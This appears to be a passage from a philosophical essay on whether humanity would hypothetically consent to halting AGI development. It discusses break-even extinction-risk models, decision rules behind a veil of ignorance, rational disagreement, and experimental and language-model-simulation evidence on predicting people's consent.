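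Carlsmith still allows idealization some use. People can make mistakes by their own standards, and they can choose to give weight to what a wiser version of themselves would say. But on his view, the wiser self's authority comes partly from that choice. A patient who trusts her better-informed self may reasonably defer to it, but the developer may never have chosen to defer to any idealized self, least of all one the group designed.

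### Three ways to lack an answer

Some of these difficulties mean that there is no fact about what people would have agreed to. Suppose the parties discuss the evidence for a month, and their decision would depend on who happened to speak first. If the theorist hasn't said who speaks first, there is no fact about what the parties would have decided, just as there may be no fact about how an untossed coin would have landed. The same is true if the parties have to be fully informed and Rosati is right that nobody could be.

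In other cases each specification gives a clear answer, but the answers differ. A permanent ban that 70% of people approve passes a majority vote but fails a 90% threshold. The claim that humanity would have consented is incomplete until someone states the rule, and the disagreement is about which rule to use.

The question can also have an answer that we cannot know. If the parties know whether AGI will kill everyone, there may well be a fact about what they would choose, but nobody alive can find it out before deciding whether to halt AGI.

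Each failure calls for a different response. Research on AI risk might reveal a hidden answer, but it can't settle whether to use a majority vote or a 90% threshold, which takes moral and political argument. Where there is no fact of the matter, the theorist must add detail to the specification and defend it. Gaus would probably advise the group to ask a less specific question, such as which halts people would all have preferred to no halt. That question can have an answer even though there may be no fact about which halt they would have chosen.

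### A test for a determinate verdict

These failures suggest that **a verdict about what humanity would have agreed to is determinate only if it holds under every defensible specification.** A specification is defensible if there are good reasons for it that don't depend on the verdict it produces. Some philosophers treat vague words similarly. A man with no hair is bald wherever we reasonably draw the line, but whether a man with thinning hair is bald depends on where we draw it.

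The test is strict, since a single specification that gives a different result defeats a verdict. That seems right when the group wants to use the agreement against people who object. The developer could fairly ask why the specification under which she agreed should count for more than an equally reasonable one under which she refused. A looser test might require only that most specifications give the same result, but the outcome would then depend on how we counted them, and anyone could change the count by adding slight variations of the ones she liked.

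The test also bars the group from giving the parties its own estimate of the risk merely because that estimate leads to a halt. Häggström's problem of vetoes rules out requiring the unanimous consent of real people.

The table applies the test to three hypothetical halts on AGI, each run by some accountable body: a six-month pause that ends automatically, a moratorium that lasts until the public approves and scientists broadly agree that AGI is safe, and a permanent ban. In the first two columns, the parties share one estimate of the risk of extinction. In the third, they disagree as real people do, and the minority rule from *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* applies to the three halts and the option of no halt. The objectors in that column prefer shorter halts to longer ones. The entries are judgements about how such parties would reason.

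| | All put the risk at 30% | All put the risk at 0.1% | Real disagreement, with a minority veto | Determinate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause | Yes | Probably not, since it delays cures for little extra safety | Yes, unless more than three-quarters object | No |
| Conditional moratorium | Yes, if they trust whoever judges the conditions | No | Yes, unless more than half object | No |
| Permanent ban | Usually not, since a moratorium protects them and can end | No | Not if more than a quarter object | Nearly, as a refusal |

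The question of a permanent ban comes closest to having a determinate answer, which is that people would refuse it. Even parties who are very afraid of AGI have a reason to prefer a moratorium that could last forever but could also be lifted. The answer isn't quite determinate, because some parties might trust nobody to judge when AGI had become safe, and others might object to artificial minds even if they were safe.

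Agreement to the six-month pause is indeterminate mainly because of the parties who put the risk at 0.1%. Including such parties is defensible only while people who study the evidence carefully can still arrive at so low a figure. If new evidence made that impossible, their column could be removed, and agreement to a short pause might become determinate. A group that intends to rely on what people would have agreed to therefore has a strong reason to publish its evidence before it acts, even though this could reveal its plan.

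## Formal models of what rational parties would choose

Even if the young person and the developer agreed on the risk, they might still disagree about a halt, because they might value life with AGI differently. Decision theory, the study of how rational people choose when they are uncertain, offers a way to separate disagreements about risk from disagreements about value.

### The break-even risk

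Suppose that building AGI leads either to extinction or to success. A person values extinction at 0, life under a halt at $h$ and life after successful AGI at $b$. If she gives extinction a probability of $p$, building AGI has an expected value of $(1-p)b$, since she gets $b$ only if everyone survives. She accepts AGI if this is at least as much as she would get from a halt:

$$(1-p)b \ge h, \quad\text{which means}\quad p \le 1 - \frac{h}{b}.$$

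The right-hand side is her break-even risk, the probability of extinction at which she is indifferent between building AGI and halting. Only the ratio of $h$ to $b$ matters, so we can set $h$ at 1. Someone who thinks successful AGI would make life a quarter better ($b = 1.25$) accepts a risk of at most 20%, rising to at most 50% if she thinks it would make life twice as good ($b = 2$).

If both people put the risk at 30%, the first wants a halt and the second doesn't, because they disagree about $b$ alone. Two people who both set $b$ at 2 will also disagree if one puts the risk at 30% and the other at 60%. They differ only in credence, the probability each assigns to extinction, so better evidence about the danger could resolve their disagreement. Evidence would settle the first pair's disagreement only if it moved their shared estimate below 20% or above 50%.

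A group that wants to know whether someone would have agreed to a halt therefore needs both numbers. The developer, at 0.1%, will want to build if AGI would make life even slightly better ($b$ above 1.001). The young person, at 30%, will want to build only if $b$ is above 1.43.

The value of $b$ is hard to determine. In standard decision theory, a person's utilities record which gambles she would accept, so a $b$ of 2 just means that she would trade life under a halt for an even chance of success or extinction. She therefore can't use the formula to decide whether to take that gamble. Economists avoid this circularity by estimating $b$ from something else, such as income or years of life, but those measures can mislead too. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) remarks that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining lifespan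 or kills them at once. Most people evidently value twice as many years less than twice as much.

### Halts that fail or only delay

The formula assumes that the halt works and lasts. Suppose instead that it fails with probability $f$ and development resumes. If the risk is then the same as before, the break-even risk doesn't change, because trying to halt is worth $(1-f)h + f(1-p)b$, which exceeds $(1-p)b$ exactly when $h$ does.

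But a failed halt could make things worse. Bostrom warns that a pause might drive the work underground or into less cooperative states, or let chips and algorithms accumulate so that AI advances explosively once the pause ends. Someone with a $b$ of 2 who puts the risk at 60% values building at 0.8 and a successful halt at 1. If the halt has an even chance of failing, and failure would raise the risk to 90%, attempting it is worth only $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.6$ to her. She would be right to refuse, even though she puts the risk of building above her break-even point.

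A halt may also end in a safer attempt to build AGI. If a person has probability $s$ of surviving the pause, and the pause lowers the risk from $p$ to $q$, she should want it when $s(1-q)$ is greater than $1-p$, leaving aside the value of the years she spends waiting. Suppose the risk is now 60%. A patient with an even chance of surviving the pause should want it only if the risk will fall below 20%, while a young person with a 99% chance should want it if the risk will fall by even half a percentage point. If the risk is now 30%, no improvement in safety could make the pause worthwhile for the patient.

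How far the risk would fall depends on how productive safety research is, and nobody has measured that. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and building more capable AI. The numbers come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which in one example puts the chance of irreversibly losing control of AI at 75% if development goes at full speed. In Gan's scenario, a company that did safety research first and then repeated its usual path of development could reduce this to 8%, but its customers would get 13% less value over five years. If safety research is less productive than Gan assumes, keeping the risk that low would take longer.

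There may also be little time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives a leader who pauses alone about twelve months before the next competitor overtakes it. A decisive halt is meant to stop competitors too, so this limit applies to a group that stops the leading companies but misses the others.

### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, estimates the benefits of AI from income and life expectancy. He imagines a planner who wants to maximise everyone's expected welfare. AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year, but using it carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. The planner should use AI if the risk is below

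$$\delta^* = 1 - \frac{U_{\text{without AI}}}{U_{\text{with AI}}},$$

where $U$ is total welfare over time. This has the same form as $1 - h/b$.

The answer depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient, γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, however rich people already are. When γ is 2 or 3, welfare has an upper limit, however much people consume. Jones sets the value of life to match the United States today, where a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times average annual consumption per person. The table gives the highest risk the planner should accept.

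| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

A threshold of 4.9% corresponds to a $b$ of about 1.05. If γ is 2, a world that grows at 10% a year is only about 5% better than one that grows at 2%, because people are already fairly close to the ceiling. Even infinite consumption adds little, but longer lives add much more. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years and raises the threshold to 29%. Jones explains that longer life is measured "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, so it doesn't lose its value as people get richer.

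Jones also has a simpler model in which the danger accumulates for as long as the AI runs. If the risk is 1% a year and γ is 1, the planner should run it for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If the risk is 2% a year, the planner should shut it down immediately. Jones says he made up both risks for illustration. Parties who agreed about everything else could reach opposite decisions if their estimates of the annual risk differed by one percentage point, and nobody knows how to estimate that risk.

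Extra consumption is worth more to the poor, so Jones expects them to accept greater risks than the rich. A group in a rich country that considered only its neighbours' interests could easily overestimate how many people would have agreed to a halt.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) make a similar comparison for AI that brings 30% growth. Their planner accepts a 45% risk if γ is 1, but only 0.28% if γ is 1.5. The second figure is far below the 4.9% that Jones finds for a γ of 2, even though a lower γ should make the planner less cautious. The gap seems to come from how Growiec and Prettner measure consumption. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum needed to stay alive, which puts utility very close to its ceiling. A year of life would then be worth more than 400 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. Jones's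 figure is more believable because it is based on how people value reductions in their own risk of death.

Growiec and Prettner also worry that the real decision will fall to a few political leaders and chief executives who are unusually willing to take existential risks. If so, the creation of AGI would be poor evidence that people generally accepted the risk.

In Jones's model, concern for future generations can strengthen or weaken the case for a halt, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, giving the future more weight lowers the threshold from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the threshold from 30% to 91%, because all the later generations would live longer as well.

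The parties might also prefer to spend money on making AI safer. In a follow-up paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that if a life is worth about $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. In most of his scenarios, this justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the danger, even when he gives no weight to future generations. People who would choose a halt over unchecked development might prefer this spending to a halt.

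### Bostrom on timing

Bostrom assumes much larger gains in lifespan than Jones does. He considers only the interests of people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence would permanently lower their death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If every year counts equally, $h$ is 40 and $b$ is 1,400, and the break-even risk is $1 - 40/1400$, or about 97%. Bostrom therefore compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette.

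The result depends heavily on those 1,400 years. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also considers a gain of only 20 years, which lowers the break-even risk to 33%. Under the original assumptions, discounting future years at 3% a year also lowers the break-even risk, to about 44%, because most of the extra centuries are too distant to count for much.

Most of the paper is about when to launch superintelligence. Waiting lets researchers make it safer, but about one person in forty dies each year in the meantime. The table shows some of the best waiting times when future years aren't discounted.

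| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The yearly fall is a share of the remaining risk, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 50% to 45%. Waiting is pointless at most levels of risk if progress is very slow, and a short wait is enough if progress is very fast. Never launching is best only if the risk is close to 99% and research isn't reducing it, or, with discounting at 3%, if the risk is 50% and there is no progress. This fits the earlier finding that even frightened parties would probably prefer a moratorium to a permanent ban.

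In a more detailed version of the model, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers have an AGI to study. The best plan is then often to reach AGI quickly and pause for months or a few years before deploying it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A decisive halt would stop development before AGI, so parties who shared his assumptions would reject most such halts, unless they also shared the fear behind the treaty on superintelligence that AGI able to automate AI research would already be too hard to control.

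Bostrom acknowledges that people's interests differ, since those who are old, ill or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. He thinks that giving priority to the worst off would therefore favour launching sooner. He also considers the view that a life is complete at about seventy and later years add little. On that view we should wait much longer, because the old would gain little and the young could lose most of a normal life. Bostrom argues that people find this view attractive only because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He may be right, but many people hold it, and a theorist who corrected it would be changing what the parties value.

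Olle Häggström, who had earlier written about the taxi driver at the drawbridge, attacks the paper in a reply. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom measures people's well-being and ignores most of their actual preferences, including the wish that there should be future generations. We can add this wish to the break-even formula by letting extinction be worse than 0. If it is worth $-e$, the break-even risk becomes

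$$\frac{b-h}{b+e}.$$

With $h = 1$ and $b = 2$, someone who values extinction at $-3$ accepts a risk of up to 20% instead of 50%. Häggström expects ordinary people to find the trade absurd, even if offered a thousand years of life at a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse. He has no survey to support this, but it is a fair challenge to anyone who infers consent from life expectancy. He also objects that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent, and thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence.

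When *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* appeared on LessWrong, a commenter predicted that people would quote its slogan and surgery metaphor in favour of acceleration, although the paper says it doesn't support any particular policy. Bostrom replied that he sees the interests of existing people as only one part of a more complex view, like a faction in a "moral parliament". Models that count future generations can give much lower figures for acceptable risk. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who care only about their own survival should accept more risk.

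Both Jones and Bostrom treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a randomly chosen 10% of people. Each individual faces the same risk in both cases. Jones notes, however, that many people think the two are not equally bad, which could justify a lower threshold. Someone who cares about her family, her country or the survival of her culture has good reason to agree, since these would probably survive the death of 10% of people but not the death of everyone.

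### Attitudes to risk behind the veil

Parties behind a veil of ignorance still need a rule for choosing between a safe option and a gamble. The three best-known proposals lead to very different choices.

Harsanyi's parties suppose that they are equally likely to be anyone and maximise expected utility. Rawls's parties use maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed a rule that lies between them. If an option leads either to a worse outcome $w$ or, with probability $P$, to a better outcome $x$, her rule values it at

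$$w + r(P)\,(x - w).$$

A person is sure of getting at least $w$, and $r(P)$ is the weight she gives to a probability $P$ of getting more. She maximizes expected utility if $r(P) = P$, and follows maximin if $r(P)$ is 0 whenever $P$ is less than 1. A cautious person falls in between, for instance with $r(P) = P^2$, which gives an even chance of improvement a weight of only a quarter.

The table applies the three rules to AGI, again with life under a halt worth 1 and extinction worth 0. In the last column, one person in ten is a dying patient whose life under a halt is worth 0.1, and successful AGI is worth 2 to everyone.

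| Highest acceptable risk | $b = 1.25$ | $b = 2$ | $b = 2$, with patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi | 20% | 50% | 55% |
| Buchak, with $r(P) = P^2$ | 11% | 29% | 36% |
| Maximin | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the risk were 40% and $b$ were 2, Harsanyi's parties would build AGI and Buchak's would halt, even though they agree about the danger and the value of every outcome. Including the patients makes both groups more willing to build, because any party might turn out to be a patient.

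Maximin rules out AGI if it carries any risk of extinction, since that outcome is worse than even the patient's life under a halt. This is hard to accept because, as Harsanyi objected, someone who followed maximin could never cross a street, since she might be run over. Maximin also cannot be used to choose between the options if the patient would die today whatever happened, since the worst outcome is then worth 0 either way.

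Rawls thought maximin made sense under three conditions: people can't estimate probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and they might otherwise face outcomes they could hardly accept. AGI clearly meets the third condition and arguably the first. It doesn't meet the second, because the minimum some people can secure under a halt is an early death.

The result also depends on whether maximin applies to outcomes or to people. Growiec and Prettner's "Rawlsian" measure of welfare counts only the consumption of the worst-off person but still multiplies the resulting welfare by the probability that humanity survives. A planner who used this measure could accept some risk of extinction to make the poorest much richer.

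Buchak argues in *Taking Risks Behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017) that when we choose for people whose attitudes to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. A group defending a halt could use this argument, since it can't know how much risk eight billion people would tolerate. But the dying patient would want AGI even if she were cautious, provided she knew who she was. With the risk function $r(P) = P^2$, she would accept a risk of up to 78%. Buchak's argument therefore supports the halt only if the parties don't know which of them are dying.

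### Spurious unanimity

Finding a halt that everyone would choose, despite their different beliefs and values, may not avoid these problems. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin showed that agreement on an action can be misleading when it rests on conflicting beliefs and conflicting values, which he called spurious unanimity.

Suppose that A and B must decide whether to continue developing AGI, and both value a halt at 0. A thinks that AGI will probably concentrate power in a few hands, with a credence of 0.9. She values concentrated power at −4 and dispersed power at +10. B has a credence of only 0.1 in concentration, but he would welcome it. He values it at +10 and dispersed power at −4. Continuing is worth the same to each of them:

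$$\text{A: } 0.9(-4) + 0.1(10) = -2.6 \qquad \text{B: } 0.1(10) + 0.9(-4) = -2.6$$

Both choose to halt. If they compared their evidence and each reached a credence of 0.5, continuing would be worth +3 to each, and both would choose to continue.

No shared credence would lead both of them to halt. A wants a halt only if her credence in concentration is above about 0.71, and B wants one only if his is below about 0.29. They therefore agree only because at least one of them is badly wrong about what AGI will do. If their values can be added together, continuing would be better in total whatever happened, because one of them would gain 10 and the other would lose 4, for a total of 6, compared with 0 under the halt.

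Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler (2004) illustrate the problem with two men who agree to fight a duel because each is confident of winning. Their agreement is a poor reason to think the duel is a good idea. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler propose that society should defer to unanimous preferences only when people agree about the relevant probabilities. They prove that this rule requires society to value outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities and to set its probabilities by a weighted average of people's credences. With equal weights, society would give concentration a probability of 0.5 and continue developing AGI, against the wishes of both A and B.

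That seems a serious drawback if the purpose of asking people was to give them a say. Gilboa, Schmeidler and Larry Samuelson later suggested a weaker test. Everyone must prefer the action given their own beliefs, and there must be at least one set of beliefs that would lead them all to prefer it if they shared it. The halt chosen by A and B fails this test. But a halt can pass even if people want it for different reasons. Someone who fears extinction and someone who fears losing his job could both come to believe that AGI threatens lives and jobs, and both would still want a halt.

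This limits Enoch's suggestion that hypothetical consent can matter whatever people's reasons for giving it. If the group cites agreement as evidence that a halt is good for people, it has to check that the agreement isn't spurious. If it wants only to respect people's choices, it can point out that A and B would both have said yes. But it would then be imposing a halt that both would reject after an honest conversation, and it could hardly claim that they would have agreed if better informed.

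### Whether rational people can keep disagreeing

If rational people with the same information had to reach the same credence, a theorist could assign that credence to all the parties. A theorem Robert Aumann proved in 1976 seems to support this premise. Suppose two people start with the same prior (the probabilities they would assign before seeing any evidence) and then learn different things. Aumann showed that if their new credences in some claim are common knowledge, those credences must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's credence, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

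To prove this, let $M$ be the set of possibilities that their common knowledge leaves open. The young person can divide $M$ according to the evidence she might have, and her credence in extinction must be 30% in every part, since otherwise the 30% wouldn't be common knowledge. The probability of extinction given $M$ is an average over those parts, so it is also 30%. The developer can divide $M$ according to her own possible evidence, and the same reasoning gives 0.1%. But if they share a prior, the probability of extinction given $M$ can have only one value, so 30% and 0.1% can't both be right.

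They can reach agreement without showing each other all their evidence. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that if two such people take turns announcing and revising their credences, they will agree after a finite number of steps, provided that the number of things they might have learned is finite. Each person learns something about the other's evidence from each credence the other announces.

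The young person and the developer could still disagree permanently if they started with different priors. Harsanyi defended the common-prior assumption, under which differences in belief come only from differences in information. Critics reply that rationality requires people to update their priors correctly but doesn't require any particular priors. Different priors often stop mattering once people share enough evidence, as when two people toss the same coin a thousand times, but nobody can observe the arrival of AGI that many times.

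To raise her estimate from 0.1% to 30%, the developer would need evidence about 430 times as likely if AGI will cause extinction as if it won't. The same evidence would raise the young person's estimate from 30% to over 99%, if it were new to her and she judged its strength the same way. They would still disagree, though both would be worried enough to accept most halts.

Permissivists think the same evidence can permit different rational credences, while defenders of the uniqueness thesis think it makes exactly one credence rational. Roger White defended uniqueness in 2005 by arguing that if someone could rationally have reached either conclusion from her evidence, she might as well have taken a pill that gave her one belief or the other at random. It seems strange to trust a belief acquired like that. Permissivists such as Miriam Schoenfield answer that people have different standards for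 weighing evidence. A person who follows her own standards isn't choosing at random, since she thinks they are the most likely to lead her to the truth. In the case of AI, one careful person may give great weight to theoretical arguments about what a superintelligence would do, while another gives more weight to past predictions of disaster that failed.

If uniqueness is true, there is a right credence for the parties to have, though people who disagree about AGI will also disagree about what that credence is. Even if the parties shared it, they might not agree to a halt, because they could still value the outcomes differently. For example, if A and B both had a credence of 0.9 in concentration, continuing would be worth −2.6 to A and +8.6 to B.

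If permissivism is true, a theorist has to consider a range of credences, and how much this matters depends on the break-even risk. Suppose the evidence permits any credence in extinction from 5% to 40%. If the parties' break-even risk were 50%, they would all build AGI. If it were 2%, they would all accept a halt that worked. If it were 20%, some rational parties would choose the halt and others would refuse it, even if they had the same evidence and wanted the same things.

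## Experiments on choosing impartially and on predicting consent

Some researchers have put real people in something like the parties' position and recorded what they chose, instead of stipulating how the parties treat risk, as Rawls, Harsanyi and Buchak do.

### Dividing income behind a veil

*Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987) tested Rawls's predictions that people behind a veil of ignorance would agree unanimously on a principle of justice, and that they would choose the difference principle, which makes the worst-off person as well off as possible.

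In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) repeated a version of this experiment with AI agents. In the original, 34 groups of five people discussed how a society should distribute income. They knew the odds of landing in each income class but not which class they would get. Each group had to agree unanimously, and its choice affected how much money its members received.

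Groups in these experiments generally agreed, but hardly any chose the difference principle. Most preferred to maximise average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, a compromise between Rawls and Harsanyi.

That is encouraging for anyone who hopes impartial people would agree about AGI. But the experimenters settled the facts in advance, so every participant accepted the same odds, whereas the young person and the developer disagree about the odds of extinction. It is also unclear what a guaranteed minimum would be for AGI, because the patient may die if AGI is halted and everyone may die if it isn't.

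The results also seem to depend on the method. Ogami, Taniguchi and Shibutani (2018) had individuals in Japan choose between imaginary societies and found that they cared more about how high the lowest income was than about the average, which is closer to what Rawls predicted.

Leong (2014), in *The Prince and the Pauper*, points out that paid experiments on the veil of ignorance always use probabilities, while Rawls's parties don't know any. Leong gave 195 people an unpaid questionnaire about identical twins who were separated at birth, one raised rich and the other poor, and who could swap places. When respondents didn't know which twin they were, 60% thought the swap fair. Only 16% thought so if they knew they were the rich twin, compared with 72% if they knew they were the poor one.

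Leong then asked how the twins should divide the rich twin's $1 million. When respondents had a 20% chance of being the rich twin, 65% wanted an equal split. When the chance was 80%, only 24% did, and 55% wanted the rich twin to keep $800,000. An unpaid questionnaire is weak evidence of what people would do, but it suggests that a veil stops making people impartial once they can guess who they are likely to be, and most healthy people can guess that they won't be the patient.

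*Cultural theory and political philosophy* argues that Rawls's cautious principles result from pessimism and a dislike of ambiguous risks, attitudes that not everyone shares. Experiments with known odds can't show how differences in these attitudes would affect a choice about AGI, where the odds are unknown.

### Saving the most lives

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, used the veil as an exercise before making a moral judgement. They ran seven experiments, four of them preregistered, with 6,261 participants.

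Huang and colleagues ran an experiment using the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley would save five others. Participants first imagined that they were equally likely to be any of the six people, and said whether, purely out of self-interest, they would want the man to be pushed. Pushing would raise their chance of living from one in six to five in six. When they then judged the ordinary version of the dilemma, they were more likely to approve of pushing than people who hadn't done the exercise. The researchers found similar shifts in a medical dilemma, a real donation to charity and a policy on self-driving cars.

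Either the arithmetic in the exercise or imagining other people's situations might have caused the shift. In an experiment to test this, 735 people considered a dilemma about a car that could save nine pedestrians by killing its passenger. Some participants imagined a one-in-ten chance of being the passenger, as impartiality requires, while others imagined a nine-in-ten chance. Both exercises needed the same arithmetic, but people who had imagined the one-in-ten chance were more willing to let the car save the pedestrians.

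Bruno et al. (2023), in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, tested two veils on dilemmas about self-driving cars, one modelled on Rawls and the other on Harsanyi. They also found that the veil affected people's judgements, but the effect seemed to depend on the order in which people received the information. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists two failed attempts to replicate a related finding that solving tricky puzzles made people more willing to sacrifice one person for several. The veil exercise is different from those puzzles, so these failures don't refute Huang and colleagues, but they are a reason to want more independent tests of their result.

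During the Covid-19 pandemic, the same exercise shifted Americans' views on a choice similar to the one between the patient and the young person. A hospital has one ventilator left, and a 65-year-old has arrived just before a 25-year-old. Without the exercise, only a third of people aged 60 or over accepted giving the ventilator to the younger patient. Most of those who first imagined an even chance of being either patient accepted it, and their judgements no longer differed from those of younger people. Age still made a difference to what people said they would want while imagining that even chance, with 83% of those aged 18 to 30 choosing the younger patient, compared with 62% of the oldest group.

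### Principles for an AI assistant

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, come closest to the subject of AI. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies and analysed the answers of 2,101. Each participant played a tree-harvesting game with three others, who were really computer programs. Some players' fields had far more trees than others. An AI assistant could either help whoever was worst off or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the best fields. Participants chose which principle the assistant would follow, some knowing which field was theirs and others not.

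In four of the five studies, the veil made people more likely to choose the principle that helped the worst off. The odds of choosing it were about nine times as high behind the veil in the first study, but two to three times as high in the two largest. The effect also appeared when participants knew that the other players were bots, which makes it harder to explain as concern for other people.

In the fifth study, Weidinger and colleagues replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", leaving only charts of the results. The veil then had no significant effect. If people's choices depend that much on how the options are described, they might also answer differently about "a pause for safety" and "one company disabling everyone's chips", even if both phrases referred to the same halt.

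Another result bears on Dworkin's objection that a choice made in ignorance shouldn't bind someone who has since learned where her interests lie. After the game, participants received a new position and chose again. Some had picked the principle for the worst off but would now gain by dropping it. Of these, in the second study, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept the principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. The citizen who accepts a halt while healthy might therefore still endorse it after falling ill. But the second round was hypothetical, so participants gave up nothing by keeping the principle, and a third of those who had chosen behind the veil still dropped it.

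### Impartial people who disagree

People behind a veil of ignorance favoured a guaranteed minimum in one set of experiments, saving the most lives in another and helping the worst off in a third. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the participants had different options. Weidinger and colleagues offered no compromise with a guaranteed minimum. In the footbridge dilemma somebody dies either way, so maximin favours neither option. But whoever writes the list of options therefore has a large influence on what impartial people choose.

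The veil can also make people disagree more. In *Moral awareness polarizes people's fairness judgments* (Kurschilgen, 2023), participants decided whether to give up money to raise or lower another person's income. Some first had to say what they thought was morally right, before they knew whether they would make the decision or be affected by it. This made them 92% more willing to give up money, but also made their choices 33% more polarised. Some paid to increase total income, and others paid to make incomes more equal.

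Kurschilgen explains this with a simple model. Each person balances money, fitting in with others and a moral ideal. If the weights on these are $c$, $n$ and $m$, and two people's ideals are $x$ and $y$, the distance between their choices is

$$\frac{m}{c+n+m}\,|x-y|.$$

When all three weights are equal, people's choices are a third as far apart as their ideals. If moral reflection raises $m$, the weight on their ideals, to four times each of the others, their choices are two-thirds as far apart as their ideals. The choices move apart because reflection weakens the influence of the desire for money, which had been making people behave alike. Of the decision-makers, 47% held ideals that favoured the largest total, 18% favoured the worst off, 18% favoured equality and 14% thought it right to be selfish.

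The wish to stay alive might similarly keep people in agreement about AGI. If they are asked to set their own interests aside, a person who thinks only God should create minds and a person who thinks humanity has a duty to cure disease may disagree more.

### Guessing what a patient would choose

A group that plans a halt in secret can't ask people whether they consent, so it has to predict their answers. Much of the evidence on such predictions comes from medicine, where relatives often act as surrogates and say what an incapacitated patient would have wanted. Researchers ask patients which treatments they would choose in an imagined illness, and separately ask the surrogates to guess the answers. Hughes, in *Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Making*, a lecture for medical students, puts the surrogates' accuracy at about 70%. The systematic review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006),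 *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, puts it at 68%. Surrogates did no better when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them.

Guessing would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question, so 68% is not impressive for people who may have known the patient for decades. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), the same researchers tried a single rule for everybody, which was to assume that patients want treatment if it gives them at least a 1% chance of keeping the ability to reason, remember and communicate. In a preliminary test, this rule did about as well as the relatives. Brian Earp and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a language model trained on a patient's own writings could do better, but they did not test this.

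A rule of this kind succeeds by predicting what most people want, so it would be wrong about Enoch's Christian Scientist. Similarly, a group that assumed everyone wants to avoid extinction would be right about nearly everyone, but it still would not know who would refuse a particular halt.

Even if the group needs only the overall share of people who would agree, its mistakes about individuals cancel out only if they are equally common in both directions. Suppose that 40% of people would accept a halt, and that the group correctly identifies 90% of them but only half of those who would refuse. It is then right about 66% of people, nearly as good as the relatives. But it also predicts that 66% of people would accept the halt ($0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.5$), when only 40% would.

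Kuroda and Saito (2021) cite earlier work showing that people tend to assume others tolerate more risk than they do themselves. A group with this bias would underestimate support for a halt. But its own conviction about the danger could lead it to overestimate support, and it is hard to say which mistake would be larger.

### Simulated people

Language models can now answer surveys in the role of particular people. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a model, which then answered questions from the General Social Survey as each person. It matched their answers about 69% of the time. When asked again two weeks later, the participants matched their own earlier answers 81% of the time, so the researchers put the model's accuracy at 85% of the participants' own.

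Later results were less encouraging. In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues compared people with their "digital twins", models given detailed information about each person, in 19 studies. The twins were about 75% accurate, but models given only a person's demographic characteristics were just as accurate. The correlation between the twins' and the people's answers was only about 0.2. A model can score well by giving the typical answer to each question, even if it can't predict who will answer differently. The twins were worse on political questions, and more accurate for people who were better educated, richer or politically moderate. The models in both studies are now old, and newer ones may do better.

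Simulations of whole experiments have similar weaknesses. Deck and colleagues report that Cui and others used language models to repeat 156 experiments from psychology and management. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, but only 46% to 63% of the interactions, in which an effect depends on another factor, such as a person's age. Interactions may matter most for predicting agreement to a halt, because a warning about AGI could frighten one person and leave another unmoved.

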